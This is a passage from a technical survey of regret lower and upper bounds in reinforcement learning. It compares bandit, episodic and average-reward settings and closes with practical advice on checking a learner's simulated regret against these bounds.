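The situation changes if some visible state may be unreachable. If attempts to leave state 1 never succeed in the poor world, the learner can never inspect state 2 there. It then has to rule out rich worlds with every possible $B$, and each attempt gives only about $1/B$ of evidence against a world with parameter $B$. Its regret must again exceed every multiple of $\log T$.

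A learner that nevertheless keeps its regret in this poor world to $10\log T$ loses at least $T/4$ in the rich world with $B=1{,}000$ until $T$ is about $10^{15}$. An even chance of reaching state 2 takes 693 attempts, which lose 346, and $10\log T$ reaches 346 only at about that $T$. This time grows exponentially with $B$. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* concludes more generally that, without the assumption that every state is reachable, no algorithm can combine logarithmic regret with a polynomial dependence on the model's parameters.

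## Comparing the bounds with those for bandits and episodic learning

Much of the difficulty in the last section came from not knowing how much a bad position can cost. In episodic learning the learner does know a limit, because the environment restarts on a schedule. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and each episode starts afresh in a state drawn from a fixed starting distribution. (From here on, $K$ alone is the number of episodes, while $K(M)$ is still the constant of the logarithmic bound. $H$ is the length of an episode and no longer a limit on the span.)

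Let $V^*_h(s)$ be the expected reward that optimal play collects from state $s$ at step $h$ until the end of the episode, and let $V^*_0$ be the average of $V^*_1$ over the starting states. The regret after $K$ episodes is $KV^*_0$ minus the expected reward that the learner collects. If the dynamics (transition probabilities and rewards) change with $h$, the learner has up to $SAH$ pairs of distributions to learn instead of $SA$.

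### Worst-case rates

For bandits, the regret lower bound is of order $\sqrt{AT}$. Osband and Van Roy reproduce a proof that every algorithm has regret of at least $\sqrt{AT}/24$ on some bandit with $A$ arms. In this bandit, every arm gives reward 1 with probability 0.25, except for one whose probability is higher by $\sqrt{A/(32T)}$. Any algorithm plays some arm at most $T/A$ times, which is too few to detect a difference of that size.

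A gap-dependent bound shows that the rate is nearly attainable. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, credit Auer and colleagues (2002) with an algorithm whose regret is of order $\log T/\Delta_a$ summed over the worse arms. Arms with gaps below some $x$ lose at most $xT$ in total, and the other arms lose about $A\log T/x$. With $x=\sqrt{A\log T/T}$, the total regret is of order $\sqrt{AT\log T}$.

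For episodic learning the rates are $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ if the dynamics are the same at every step and $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ if they change. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, gave the first complete proof for changing dynamics. They show that for every algorithm and every $K\ge HSA$ there is a model on which

$$\mathrm{Reg}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

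Each episode in their construction begins in a waiting state. The learner can leave it at any of roughly the first $H/3$ steps and enter a tree of states, where each leaf has $A$ actions. A leaf action leads to a good state with probability 1/2 and to a bad state otherwise, except that one action in one leaf, taken at one particular step, leads to the good state with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. The process then stays in the good or bad state until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, and only late in the episode, so the learner loses no reward by waiting.

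The learner therefore faces a bandit with at least $HSA/12$ arms, in which an episode is one play and a success is worth at least $H/3$. The bandit rate then gives $H\sqrt{HSAK}$. Without the waiting state, the timing no longer matters, so the number of arms is of order $SA$ and the rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$.

The theorem requires $S\ge6$, $A\ge2$, a number of states that exactly fills the tree, and an episode length at least three times the number of levels in the tree. An appendix removes the requirement that the states exactly fill the tree. The proof drops a square from one factor, but the stated constant still holds because the construction always has at least eight arms. With $S=9$, $A=5$, $H=20$ and $K=10{,}000$, the rate is 60,000 and the proved lower bound on the loss is about 510.

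### Episodes or steps

Many papers write $T$ for the number of steps, $KH$, as *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) does. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues write $T$ for the number of episodes. The same formula can therefore stand for two different results:

| Dynamics | In episodes | In steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | 13,400 |
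| Changing | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ | 60,000 |

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the episodic lower bound as $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, where $T$ counts steps, without mentioning the dynamics. This bound is correct if the dynamics change between steps within an episode. If they stay the same, it is too high by a factor of $\sqrt H$, which is 4.5 in the example.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues seem to make this mistake themselves. They write that the Q-learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues (2018) matches their lower bound of $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, where $T$ counts episodes. Jin and colleagues do prove regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, but their $T$ counts steps. Over $K$ episodes their bound is therefore $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Chen and colleagues list several later algorithms that attain $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ up to logarithms.

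### An episodic problem as an endless one

To compare these rates with the average-reward ones, include the step number in the state. Osband and Van Roy describe an episodic model in this way, as an endless model with states $(s,h)$, whose clock the learner knows. After step $H$ the process moves to a fresh starting state. The new model has $SH$ states, and its optimal gain is $g^*=V^*_0/H$. Its bias is

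$$b^*(s,h)=V^*_h(s)-(H-h+1)\,g^*,$$

which is the reward still to come minus the average reward for the remaining steps. Substituting this into the optimality equation confirms it. Since $V^*_h(s)$ lies between 0 and $H-h+1$, the bias lies between $-Hg^*$ and $H(1-g^*)$, so its span is at most $H$. The gap of an action is

$$\Delta_h(s,a)=V^*_h(s)-Q^*_h(s,a),$$

where $Q^*_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ and then playing optimally until the episode ends. The regret identity has no leftover term here, because the bias of a fresh starting state is zero on average.

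In the Low/High model from the second section, with three-step episodes that start in Low, optimal play earns 1 per episode, so $g^*=1/3$, and the span is 1.17. Action $b$ has a gap of 0.1 at each of the first two steps and a gap of zero at the third, where the episode ends before the learner could benefit from being in High.

Substituting $SH$ for the number of states, $H$ for the span and $KH$ for $T$ into the average-reward rate gives

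$$\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)\,SAT}\ \longrightarrow\ \sqrt{H\cdot SH\cdot A\cdot KH}=\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

This rate applies when the dynamics change from step to step. If they are the same at every step, the model still has $SH$ states but only $SA$ pairs of distributions to learn. Replacing $SH$ with $S$ gives $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$, the correct rate for this case.

### What the translation proves

Upper bounds carry over rigorously to episodic learning if the dynamics change within an episode. The endless version is weakly communicating, so an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ on such models has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ on episodic ones. This rate holds only after a long burn-in. With a known limit on the span, Zamir and colleagues' guarantee for FOCUS reaches the optimal rate after about $H^3S^3A$ episodes, or 29 million in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms.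 Chen and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues (2024) with an episodic algorithm whose regret is of order $\min\{\sqrt{H^3SAK},\,HK\}$ up to logarithms. It reaches the optimal rate after about $HSA$ episodes, or 900 in the example. The general lower bound on the burn-in with a known span, $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SA$ steps, also translates to $HSA$ episodes.

Translating episodic problems into average-reward ones can only check that the two lower bounds are consistent. The average-reward theorem provides a hard model among all models with $SH$ states and span of order $H$, but that model does not restart every $H$ steps. Episodic models form a smaller class, which can have a smaller worst case, so the episodic bound needs its own construction. Before their paper, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues knew of no precise proof even of $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. Researchers had inferred that bound from $\sqrt{DSAT}$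 by treating $H$ as the diameter.

Pooling data across steps requires a separate argument in both directions. A general average-reward algorithm treats $(s,1)$ and $(s,2)$ as unrelated states, so it cannot benefit when the dynamics are the same at every step.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues justify replacing $D$ with $H$ by remarking that travel between any two reachable states takes at most $2H$ steps on average. This can fail if transitions are random. Suppose $H=20$ and some state has at most a 0.01 probability of being reached in each episode under every policy. Getting there then takes at least 100 episodes on average, or about 2,000 steps, but the span is still at most 20.

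### The constant for a fixed episodic model

*A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, by Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, gives the episodic counterpart of the communicating bound. Consider a learner whose regret is at most a constant times $K^\alpha$ in every model of the class, with $0<\alpha<1$. Then

$$\liminf_{K\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}}{\log K}\ \ge\ \inf_\eta\sum_{s,a,h}\eta_h(s,a)\,\Delta_h(s,a),$$

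where the weights $\eta$ must provide evidence of at least $1-\alpha$ against every confusing model. They must also respect the dynamics. The weight on a state at step $h$ must equal the flow into it from step $h-1$, and at step 1 only possible starting states can have weight. A consistent learner satisfies the condition for every $\alpha>0$, so the requirement becomes one unit of evidence.

The theorem also assumes that all optimal policies visit the states with the same probabilities. This assumption seems to serve only to simplify the proof. If we leave out states that no policy can reach at a given step, the endless version is communicating, and Boone and Maillard's theorem applies to it without this assumption. Its bound has $\log(KH)$ in place of $\log K$, which makes no difference in the limit.

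Restarts also allow co-exploration without regret, because all optimal policies start from the same distribution and the learner can switch from one to another between episodes.

### When the constant is a plain sum

Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that the episodic constant is a plain sum, as in a bandit, if the dynamics can vary freely from step to step and optimal play has a positive probability of visiting every state at every step. For a consistent learner it is

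$$\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac{\Delta_h(s,a)}{C_h(s,a)},$$

where $C_h$ is the cost $C$ from the recurrent formula with $V^*$ in place of the bias. The condition corresponds to the one for average reward, where optimal play must be able to get from any state to any other. (A fixed starting state violates the episodic condition as stated, but only through states that no policy can reach at step 1, which we can drop.)

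The Low/High episodes satisfy this condition. At each of the first two steps, $b$ adds 4.97, so the constant is 9.93 if the dynamics may change from step to step. If the learner knows that they stay the same, trying $b$ at one step also gives evidence about the other, and the constant is 4.97. The two worst-case rates differ by a factor of $H$ inside the square root for the same reason.

The fourth section's span estimate also applies here. The values at the next step have span at most $H-h$, so each term is at most $(1+(H-h)^2)/(2\Delta_h(s,a))$. Tirinzoni and colleagues state the estimate as $2(H-h)^2/\Delta_h(s,a)$, which cannot be right at the last step, because with $H=1$ it would make the constant zero for every bandit.

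If optimal play never visits some states, the plain sum can be far too low. Tirinzoni and colleagues show this with a tree from Xu and colleagues (2021). Each episode descends a binary tree from the root to a leaf, where the learner picks one of $A$ actions. The learner knows the tree. Rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0, except that one action at one leaf has mean 0.1.

With ten levels and four actions per leaf, the tree has 1,023 states. Only 12 actions have a positive gap: the nine that leave the best path and the three other actions in the best leaf. Each adds 20 to the plain sum, for a total of 240. But the learner has to test all 2,047 leaf actions other than the best one, and each episode can test only one of them, at a loss of 0.1, so the true constant is at least 40,940.

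The plain sum of inverse gaps can also be far too high. For example, a three-level tree could have two actions per leaf, a best leaf action with mean 1, and a leaf action with mean 0.001 on the other side of the root. Two actions on that poorer side would have a gap of 0.001, so the inverse gaps would add up to at least 2,000. The true constant is at most 168, because the learner has to establish that the poorer side is worse but doesn't need to find the best action there.

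Tirinzoni and colleagues left open how to attain their constant in general. Boone's ECoE settles the case where the learner knows the transitions and the rewards meet the algorithm's conditions, because its guarantee then applies to the endless version. With unknown transitions, the guarantee does not apply as stated, because it requires the learner to know either everything or nothing about a state-action pair's transitions, and here the learner already knows that step $h$ leads to step $h+1$.

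### Bounds that fix the gaps but not the model

Much of the episodic literature proves a third kind of bound, which fixes the gaps and then takes the hardest model that has them. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, analysed an optimistic algorithm called StrongEuler. As Chen and colleagues restate the result for changing dynamics, its regret is of order

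$$\Big(\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac{H^3}{\Delta_h(s,a)}+\frac{H^3\,|Z|}{\Delta_{\min}}+SAH^4\max\{S,H\}\Big)\log K$$

up to further logarithms. Here $Z$ is the set of zero-gap actions over all states and steps, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive gap.

The second term has no counterpart in the bandit bound. Simchowitz and Jamieson showed that optimistic algorithms of this type must incur regret of order $S\log K/\Delta_{\min}$ on some models. Xu and colleagues used the tree above to extend this result to every consistent learner, with regret of order $SA\log K/\Delta_{\min}$.

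Chen and colleagues improve $H^3$ to $H^2$ in the first two terms, for an algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation. They also replace $H^2$ with a variance when that is smaller. The variance is the expected total over an episode, given that the episode visits a particular state at a particular step, for the worst such state and policy. They prove that for any algorithm and any set of sufficiently small gaps, some model with gaps of that order has regret of at least order

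$$\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac{L}{\Delta_h(s,a)}\log K,$$

where $L$ is the variance, which can be anything from 1 to $H^2$. This matches the first term of their upper bound up to logarithms. No lower bound yet matches the term with $\Delta_{\min}$.

The variance has to be conditional because rarely visited states contribute to the constant in full. In a ten-step version of their construction, each step has a choice state that the process enters once in a thousand episodes. One action there gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.50, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.49. The learner needs to try the worse action about $5{,}000 \log K$ times, losing 0.1 each time, so each choice state adds 500 to the constant. But a choice state doesn't get $5{,}000 \log K$ visits until about 90 million episodes have passed, and before then the formula overstates the loss.

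*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves a gap-dependent lower bound for linear MDPs of dimension $d$. For $K\ge(dH^3/\Delta_{\min}^2)^2$, every algorithm has expected regret of at least order $dH^3\log K/\Delta_{\min}$ on some model. The paper's upper bound is larger by a factor of $d$, up to logarithms.

### The settings side by side

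The worst-case rates below leave out constants and logarithms, and the average-reward rate is for spans of at least 1.

| Setting | Constant of the logarithm | Worst-case rate | What limits exploration | Attained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $\sum\Delta_a/\mathcal K_a$ | $\sqrt{AT}$ | Evidence about each arm | Both |
| Average reward, recurrent | $\sum\Delta/C$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ | Evidence about each pair | Both |
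| Average reward, communicating | Linear program with flow balance | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ | Evidence, and reward lost on the way to it | Rate; constant with an oracle |
| Episodic, changing dynamics | The same program on $SH$ states | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | Evidence, and the chance of reaching a state within an episode | Rate; constant in special cases |
| Episodic, same dynamics | The same program, with the steps tied together | $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | As above, but steps share evidence | Rate; constant in special cases |

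### Choosing a setting and carrying bounds across

A bandit bound is appropriate if an action has no effect on later choices. An episodic bound is appropriate if the environment restarts after a fixed number of steps, whatever the learner does. If the timing of restarts depends on the learner's actions, as in a game that lasts until the player loses, the average-reward model is the better choice, with each restart treated as an ordinary transition.

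Several errors are easy to make when moving a bound from one setting to another, besides confusing episodes with steps:

- **Setting the span to zero.** A bandit has span 0, so $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ would suggest no regret at all. Noise in the rewards forces regret even when position does not matter. The safe form is $\sqrt{(\mathrm{sp}(b^*)+1)SAT}$.
- **Mixing reward scales.** The episodic rates above assume rewards of up to 1 per step. If a paper scales the total reward of an episode to at most 1, all of its regret bounds shrink by a factor of $H$.
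- **Reading a bound for given gaps as a bound for every model.** The bounds of Chen and colleagues and of the 2026 paper on linear MDPs provide some hard model with the given gaps. Another model with the same gaps can be much easier, as the tree with the poor side shows.
- **Comparing expected regret with a high-probability bound.** Some guarantees for linear MDPs grow with $\log(1/\delta)$ and not with $K$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure. They do not contradict a lower bound of order $\log K$ on expected regret. A failed run can lose up to $KH$, so a guarantee on the average needs $\delta$ of about $1/K$, which brings $\log K$ back.
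- **Cutting an endless problem into artificial episodes.** Take the rich world from the last section with $B=100$, where the better state takes 100 steps on average to reach. Over a block of 100 steps or fewer, the best plan from the first state is to stay. An episodic algorithm that learns this plan has no regret within any block, but it loses 1/2 per step against $g^*$ for as long as it runs.

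## Checking a learner's measured regret against the bound

To compare a learner with a lower bound, we can simulate the learner on a fully known model $M$, average its regret over many runs and plot the average next to $K(M)\log T$. The plot is easy to misread, mostly because the bound holds only as $T \to \infty$.

### What to compute and what to plot

Policy improvement gives $g^*$ and $b^*$, from which we compute the gap of every state-action pair and then $K(M)$, using the formulas of the earlier sections. Before any learning, we can test the gaps by simulating a fixed bad policy. In the Low/High model, always playing $b$ should lose 0.0556 per step, both in measured regret and in summed gaps. The two should differ only by the leftover term of the regret identity. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* prints this term with the opposite sign, so using its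 version of the identity will produce a mismatch of up to twice the span.

The sum of the gaps is a better quantity to plot than raw regret because it is much less noisy. For example, if a learner in the Low/High model always plays $a$ for a million steps, its gaps sum to zero in every run, but estimating its regret from rewards with a standard error of 5 would take 10,000 runs.

Some noise remains because a learner's choices differ from run to run, and the bound concerns the average over all runs. Suppose a learner settles on $b$ by bad luck in one run out of a thousand and loses 55,600 in that run. This adds 56 to its average regret, nearly as much as the whole bound, but a batch of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such run. The median would not show these rare losses even in a larger batch. Balsubramani uses 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps in one experiment, and a second batch of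 1,000 runs changed one learner's ratio of regret to the bound from 0.42 to 0.44.

All the runs must use the same model, because the constant $K(M)$ in the bound depends on the model $M$. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, average one comparison over 100 runs, each on a new random ergodic model with five states and two actions. This is a fair way to rank algorithms, but it leaves no single $K(M)$ to plot against the measured regret. The average of $K(M)$ over the random models may not be usable either. $K(M)$ grows like $1/\Delta$ for small gaps $\Delta$, so its average is infinite if the probability density of $\Delta$ stays above a positive constant near zero.

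On real data the true model is unknown, and an error of 0.001 in the estimate of $g^*$ shifts the measured regret over a million steps by 1,000. It is better to fit a model to the data and simulate the learner on it. The bound then uses the fitted model's constant $K$, which may be far from the true model's because, as Boone shows, $K$ is discontinuous in the model.

### The early phase, when regret is nearly linear

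At first, no learner has enough data to prefer one action to another. Garivier and colleagues prove this for every bandit, under the mild condition that the learner plays the best of the $A$ arms at least $T/A$ times on average, as random play would.

Take a worse arm $a$ that the learner plays in a share $x<1/A$ of its steps. In a rival where $a$ is the best arm, the condition makes this share at least $1/A$. The evidence inequality then gives

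$$xT\,\mathcal K_a\ \ge\ \mathrm{kl}(x,1/A)\ \ge\ \frac A2\Big(\frac1A-x\Big)^2.$$

Replacing $x$ by $1/A$ on the left and solving for $x$ on the right gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N_T(a)]\ \ge\ \frac TA\Big(1-\sqrt{2T\mathcal K_a}\Big).$$

Up to $T=1/(8\mathcal K_a)$, the learner plays the worse arm at least half as often as random play would. For arms with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, this phase lasts at least 625 steps. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling 1,000 times on these arms, and the phase seemed to last longer than the theorem guarantees.

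In this example the asymptotic formula is $50\log T$, which is 322 at step 625. Playing the worse arm at every step would lose only 6.25 by then. The formula exceeds the largest possible regret until about step 54,000.

The phase also grows with the number of arms. For seven arms with success probabilities between 0.043 and 0.05, the inequality above covers 231 steps. A second theorem, which counts all the worse arms together, covers 1,619 steps. It also requires that the learner treat identical best arms alike and play the best arms at least as often when the other arms get worse.

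The same argument works in an MDP. In the slow Low/High model, suppose the learner uses $b$ in at least half its visits to Low whenever $b$ is the better action. Each use of $b$ gives at most 0.00113 of evidence against the closest rival model. To use $b$ in less than a quarter of its visits to Low, the learner would need evidence of at least $2(1/4)^2=0.125$, which takes more than 440 steps.

### Why good learners stay below $K(M)\log T$

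The regret of the best bandit algorithms is below the asymptotic formula by a term of order $\log\log T$. The finite-horizon bound of Garivier and colleagues from the third section has explicit constants, but with two arms and a constant of 1 in its limit on plays of a worse arm, it is negative until about $T=10^{14}$. Sharper constants would make it positive earlier, but as it stands the bound is no use for checking any simulation.

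The growth of the regret is more informative than its level. By the estimate in the fourth section, the rule of IMED-RL would try $b$ about 360 times in a million steps in the Low/High model, which is 0.52 times the 686 given by the formula. The same estimate for 100,000 steps is 261 tries, so the last tenfold increase in $T$ adds 99 tries, which is 0.87 times the 114 added by the formula. On a plot with a logarithmic time axis, a good learner's curve therefore runs nearly parallel to the bound long before the two are close.

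Balsubramani tested three learners on a textbook model of machine maintenance with four states. The learner knows nothing about the transitions, and the only critical suboptimal pair is doing nothing when the machine shows major deterioration. After 100,000 steps, UCRL2's regret was about 83 times $K(M)\log T$. IMED-RL, which attains the constant $K(M)$ in the limit, was still below the bound. PSRL, the version of Thompson sampling for MDPs, was also below it. PSRL draws a model from its posterior distribution and follows that model's optimal policy.

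IMED-RL had tried the critical action 0.70 times as often as the formula requires, and this ratio was still rising. PSRL's ratio peaked at about step 160 and had fallen to 0.41. For a consistent learner the ratio must eventually reach 1 or more, so a falling ratio is a reason to run the simulation longer.

### Simulating the rival as well

Simulating the learner on a rival model explains the shortfall. Balsubramani changed the critical pair so that doing nothing was better than an overhaul by 2% of the original gap. After 100,000 steps in this rival, IMED-RL still chose the overhaul in 23% of its visits to the deteriorated state, and PSRL did so in 30%. For IMED-RL, the evidence that this behavior requires in the true model is at most $\log(1/0.23)=1.5$, far below $\log T=11.5$. The full $\log T$ is necessary when the learner has low regret in the rival, which it had not yet achieved.

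The evidence inequality from the third section also provides a test that is valid for every learner at every horizon. Choose a rival that differs from $M$ at one pair $(s,a)$. Simulate the learner on both models, and let $p$ and $q$ be the average share of visits to $s$ in which it takes $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(s,a)]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(p,q)}{\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M\,\|\,M')}.$$

If the simulated counts violate this inequality by more than sampling error, there is a mistake in the code or in the divergence. But the inequality can be loose. Balsubramani found that it accounts for only 16% to 37% of the plays that asymptotically optimal algorithms make in 20,000 steps on bandits built from movie ratings.

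### Policies that never learn

A learner's regret can also fall below the curve because the learner happens to suit the model. Balsubramani's second example is a model of engine replacement in city buses, which John Rust fitted to fleet data. The state is the bus's mileage, divided into 18 bins of 25,000 miles, and a bus that reaches the top bin always gets a new engine. The optimal policy replaces the engine once the mileage reaches 375,000, and $K(M)=1.965$.

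The table compares the formula with the regret of two fixed policies, one that replaces the engine one bin too late and one that waits for the top bin. Their losses per step follow from the points where Balsubramani finds their regret crosses the formula's value.

| Steps | $K(M)\log T$ | One bin too late | Waiting for the top bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 22.6 | 3.4 | 13 |
| $10^6$ | 27.1 | 34 | 132 |
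| $10^7$ | 31.7 | 338 | 1,320 |

At 100,000 steps, both policies had less regret than the "lower bound", although neither learns anything. At a million steps, IMED-RL had found the optimal threshold in all 500 runs, and its regret was about 7.6.

PSRL with a uniform prior and UCRL2 both behaved like the policy in the last column. UCRL2's confidence sets are so wide that, until about step $10^9$, keeping the engine looks better than replacing it. PSRL never tries an early replacement, so it keeps its prior belief that a replaced engine is equally likely to land in any of the 18 bins. The chance that a sampled model makes replacement look better is then about $10^{-27}$ each time it plans. A simulation that stopped at 100,000 steps would have shown both algorithms well below the bound.

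### Testing a worst-case bound

A low regret on one benchmark does not contradict a worst-case bound, and Boone and Gaujal point out that the worst model depends on the algorithm and is hard to find. We can check a learner without finding that model, because the proof bounds the average regret over all possible positions of the good action. We can build the merged model from the seventh section, hide the good action at a random position in each run, and average the regret over the runs. With the numbers used there ($D=100$, $S=20$, $A=10$ and $T=10^8$), this average must be at least 25,900 for every learner. The difference $\varepsilon$ depends on the horizon, so each point on the plot needs its own set of models.

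### The regret of exploration

Average regret also doesn't show when a learner loses reward. UCRL2 and its successors keep one policy for a whole episode, which ends when the visit count of some state-action pair has doubled. Boone and Gaujal observed that, under this rule, periods of suboptimal play keep getting longer, even late in a run.

Suppose a learner in the Low/High model has tried $b$ about $49.7\log t$ times by step $t$, which is 686 times at $t=10^6$. If the learner returns to $b$, its count must double to 1,372 before the episode ends. That episode adds 69 to the regret, as much as all the earlier tries of $b$ together.

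Boone and Gaujal call a moment an exploration time if the learner drops a policy that is optimal from its current state for one that may lead to an action with a positive gap. Let $t_1,t_2,\ldots$ be these times. The regret of exploration is the expected loss in the $T$ steps after such a moment, late in the run:

$$\mathrm{RegExp}(T)=\limsup_{i\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=t_i}^{t_i+T}\Delta(S_t,A_t)\Big].$$

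$T$ is the length of a time window whose start tends to infinity. Under the doubling rule, bad episodes eventually outlast any fixed window, so the learner plays badly throughout the window. Boone and Gaujal prove that the regret of exploration then grows linearly in $T$ on recurrent models where exploration never stops. The theorem covers every no-regret learner that plays one policy at a time and changes it only after some count has risen by an amount that grows without limit. UCRL2, SCAL, EBF and PMEVI-DT all use such a rule, some with small variations.

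### Ending episodes sooner

Their remedy is the vanishing multiplicative rule. An episode that began at step $t_k$ ends when the pair about to be used satisfies

$$N_t(s,a)\ >\ \big(1+f(t_k)\big)\max\{1,N_{t_k}(s,a)\},$$

where $f$ decreases to zero. The doubling rule is nearly the same condition with $f=1$. With $f(t)=\sqrt{\log t/t}$, the learner in the example reconsiders its policy after three more tries of $b$ instead of 686.

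It may choose $b$ again, but not for long. After $n$ tries, the bonus that makes an uncertain action look attractive is about $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log t/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one observation. Another $m$ tries shrink the bonus by about $\sigma m\sqrt{\log t/(2n^3)}$, while chance moves the average by about $\sigma\sqrt m/n$. The shrinkage is larger once $m$ exceeds $2n/\log t$. Because $n$ is itself proportional to $\log t$ for a suboptimal action, this number does not grow with time:

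| Step $t$ | Tries of $b$ so far | Further tries under doubling | Tries until the shrinkage exceeds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 343 | 343 | 99 |
| $10^6$ | 686 | 686 | 99 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1,372 | 1,372 | 99 |

For optimal pairs $n$ is proportional to $t$, so their estimates barely move during such a period. Boone and Gaujal call the two behaviors shrinking and shaking. Their theorem concerns KLUCRL, a variant of UCRL2 that Filippi, Cappé and Garivier introduced in 2010 and that builds its confidence sets from KL divergences. With the new rule, it has these guarantees:

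- If $f(t)$ is at least of order $t^{-1/2}$, the worst-case regret over models of diameter less than $D$ is $O(DS\sqrt{AT\log T})$, as with doubling.
- If $f$ is positive, the regret on a fixed model is $O(\log T\,\log\log T)$.
- If $f(t)\log t$ tends to zero, the regret of exploration is $O(\log T)$.

The first condition limits the number of policy changes. With $f(t)=\sqrt{\log t/t}$, which meets all three conditions, the learner plans about 600 times in a million steps, compared with about 20 times per optimal pair under doubling.

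The last two guarantees hold for two classes of models. The paper calls the first class ergodic, but it makes a stricter assumption: without prior knowledge, every action must be able to lead to every state in one step. The second class contains communicating models for which the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible. In both classes, rewards are 0 or 1 with means strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the Low/High model because its rewards are deterministic. Both guarantees also require that exploration never stops in the model and that small changes in the rewards don't change which pairs have zero gap.

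The experimental results are consistent with the theory. Boone and Gaujal ran UCRL2, KLUCRL and UCRL2B under both rules on a fixed random model with five states and two actions, averaging over 256 runs. The new rule lowered the average regret of all three algorithms and made the bad periods in single runs much shorter, though KLUCRL still had an occasional long one. On a small ergodic model, the regret of UCRL2 and UCRL2B also varied less from run to run.

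Since no simulation can reach a limit at infinity, the experiment used the largest average loss after any exploration time between steps $10^5$ and $10^6$ instead. It ran on a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard benchmark in which the learner swims against a current to reach the best reward. For all three algorithms, the loss grew linearly with the window under the doubling rule and more slowly under the new rule. The learner can move only to neighbouring states in RiverSwim, so the theorem can apply here only if the learner knows which moves are possible.

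### Faults to check for

When a simulation and a bound disagree, five faults are worth ruling out before blaming either the theorem or the algorithm.

1. The gaps may come from immediate rewards, or from the bias of the policy under test. The fixed-policy simulation described above exposes both errors.
2. The learner may know more than the class allows. In the fourth section's example with the extra action $c$, a learner that knows which transitions are possible should be compared with 4.97, not with 5.69.
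3. The learner may not be consistent. Run it on the closest rival for each critical pair. If its regret there keeps growing in proportion to $T$, the logarithmic bound does not apply to it.
4. The chain may be periodic, which can stop value iteration from converging. With two states that alternate and pay 1 and 0, the increments switch between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for ever. Averaging each new set of values with the previous one gives increments of $(0.25,0.25)$ from the second round on, which is half the gain of 0.5. Use this only to find $g^*$ and $b^*$. Computing $C(s,a)$ from a model with added pauses would give the wrong evidence per try.
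5. The horizon may be too short for the bound. Compare $K(M)\log T$ with the loss of the worst fixed policy over $T$ steps, and check any stated condition, such as $T\ge DSA$ for the bound of Jaksch and colleagues.
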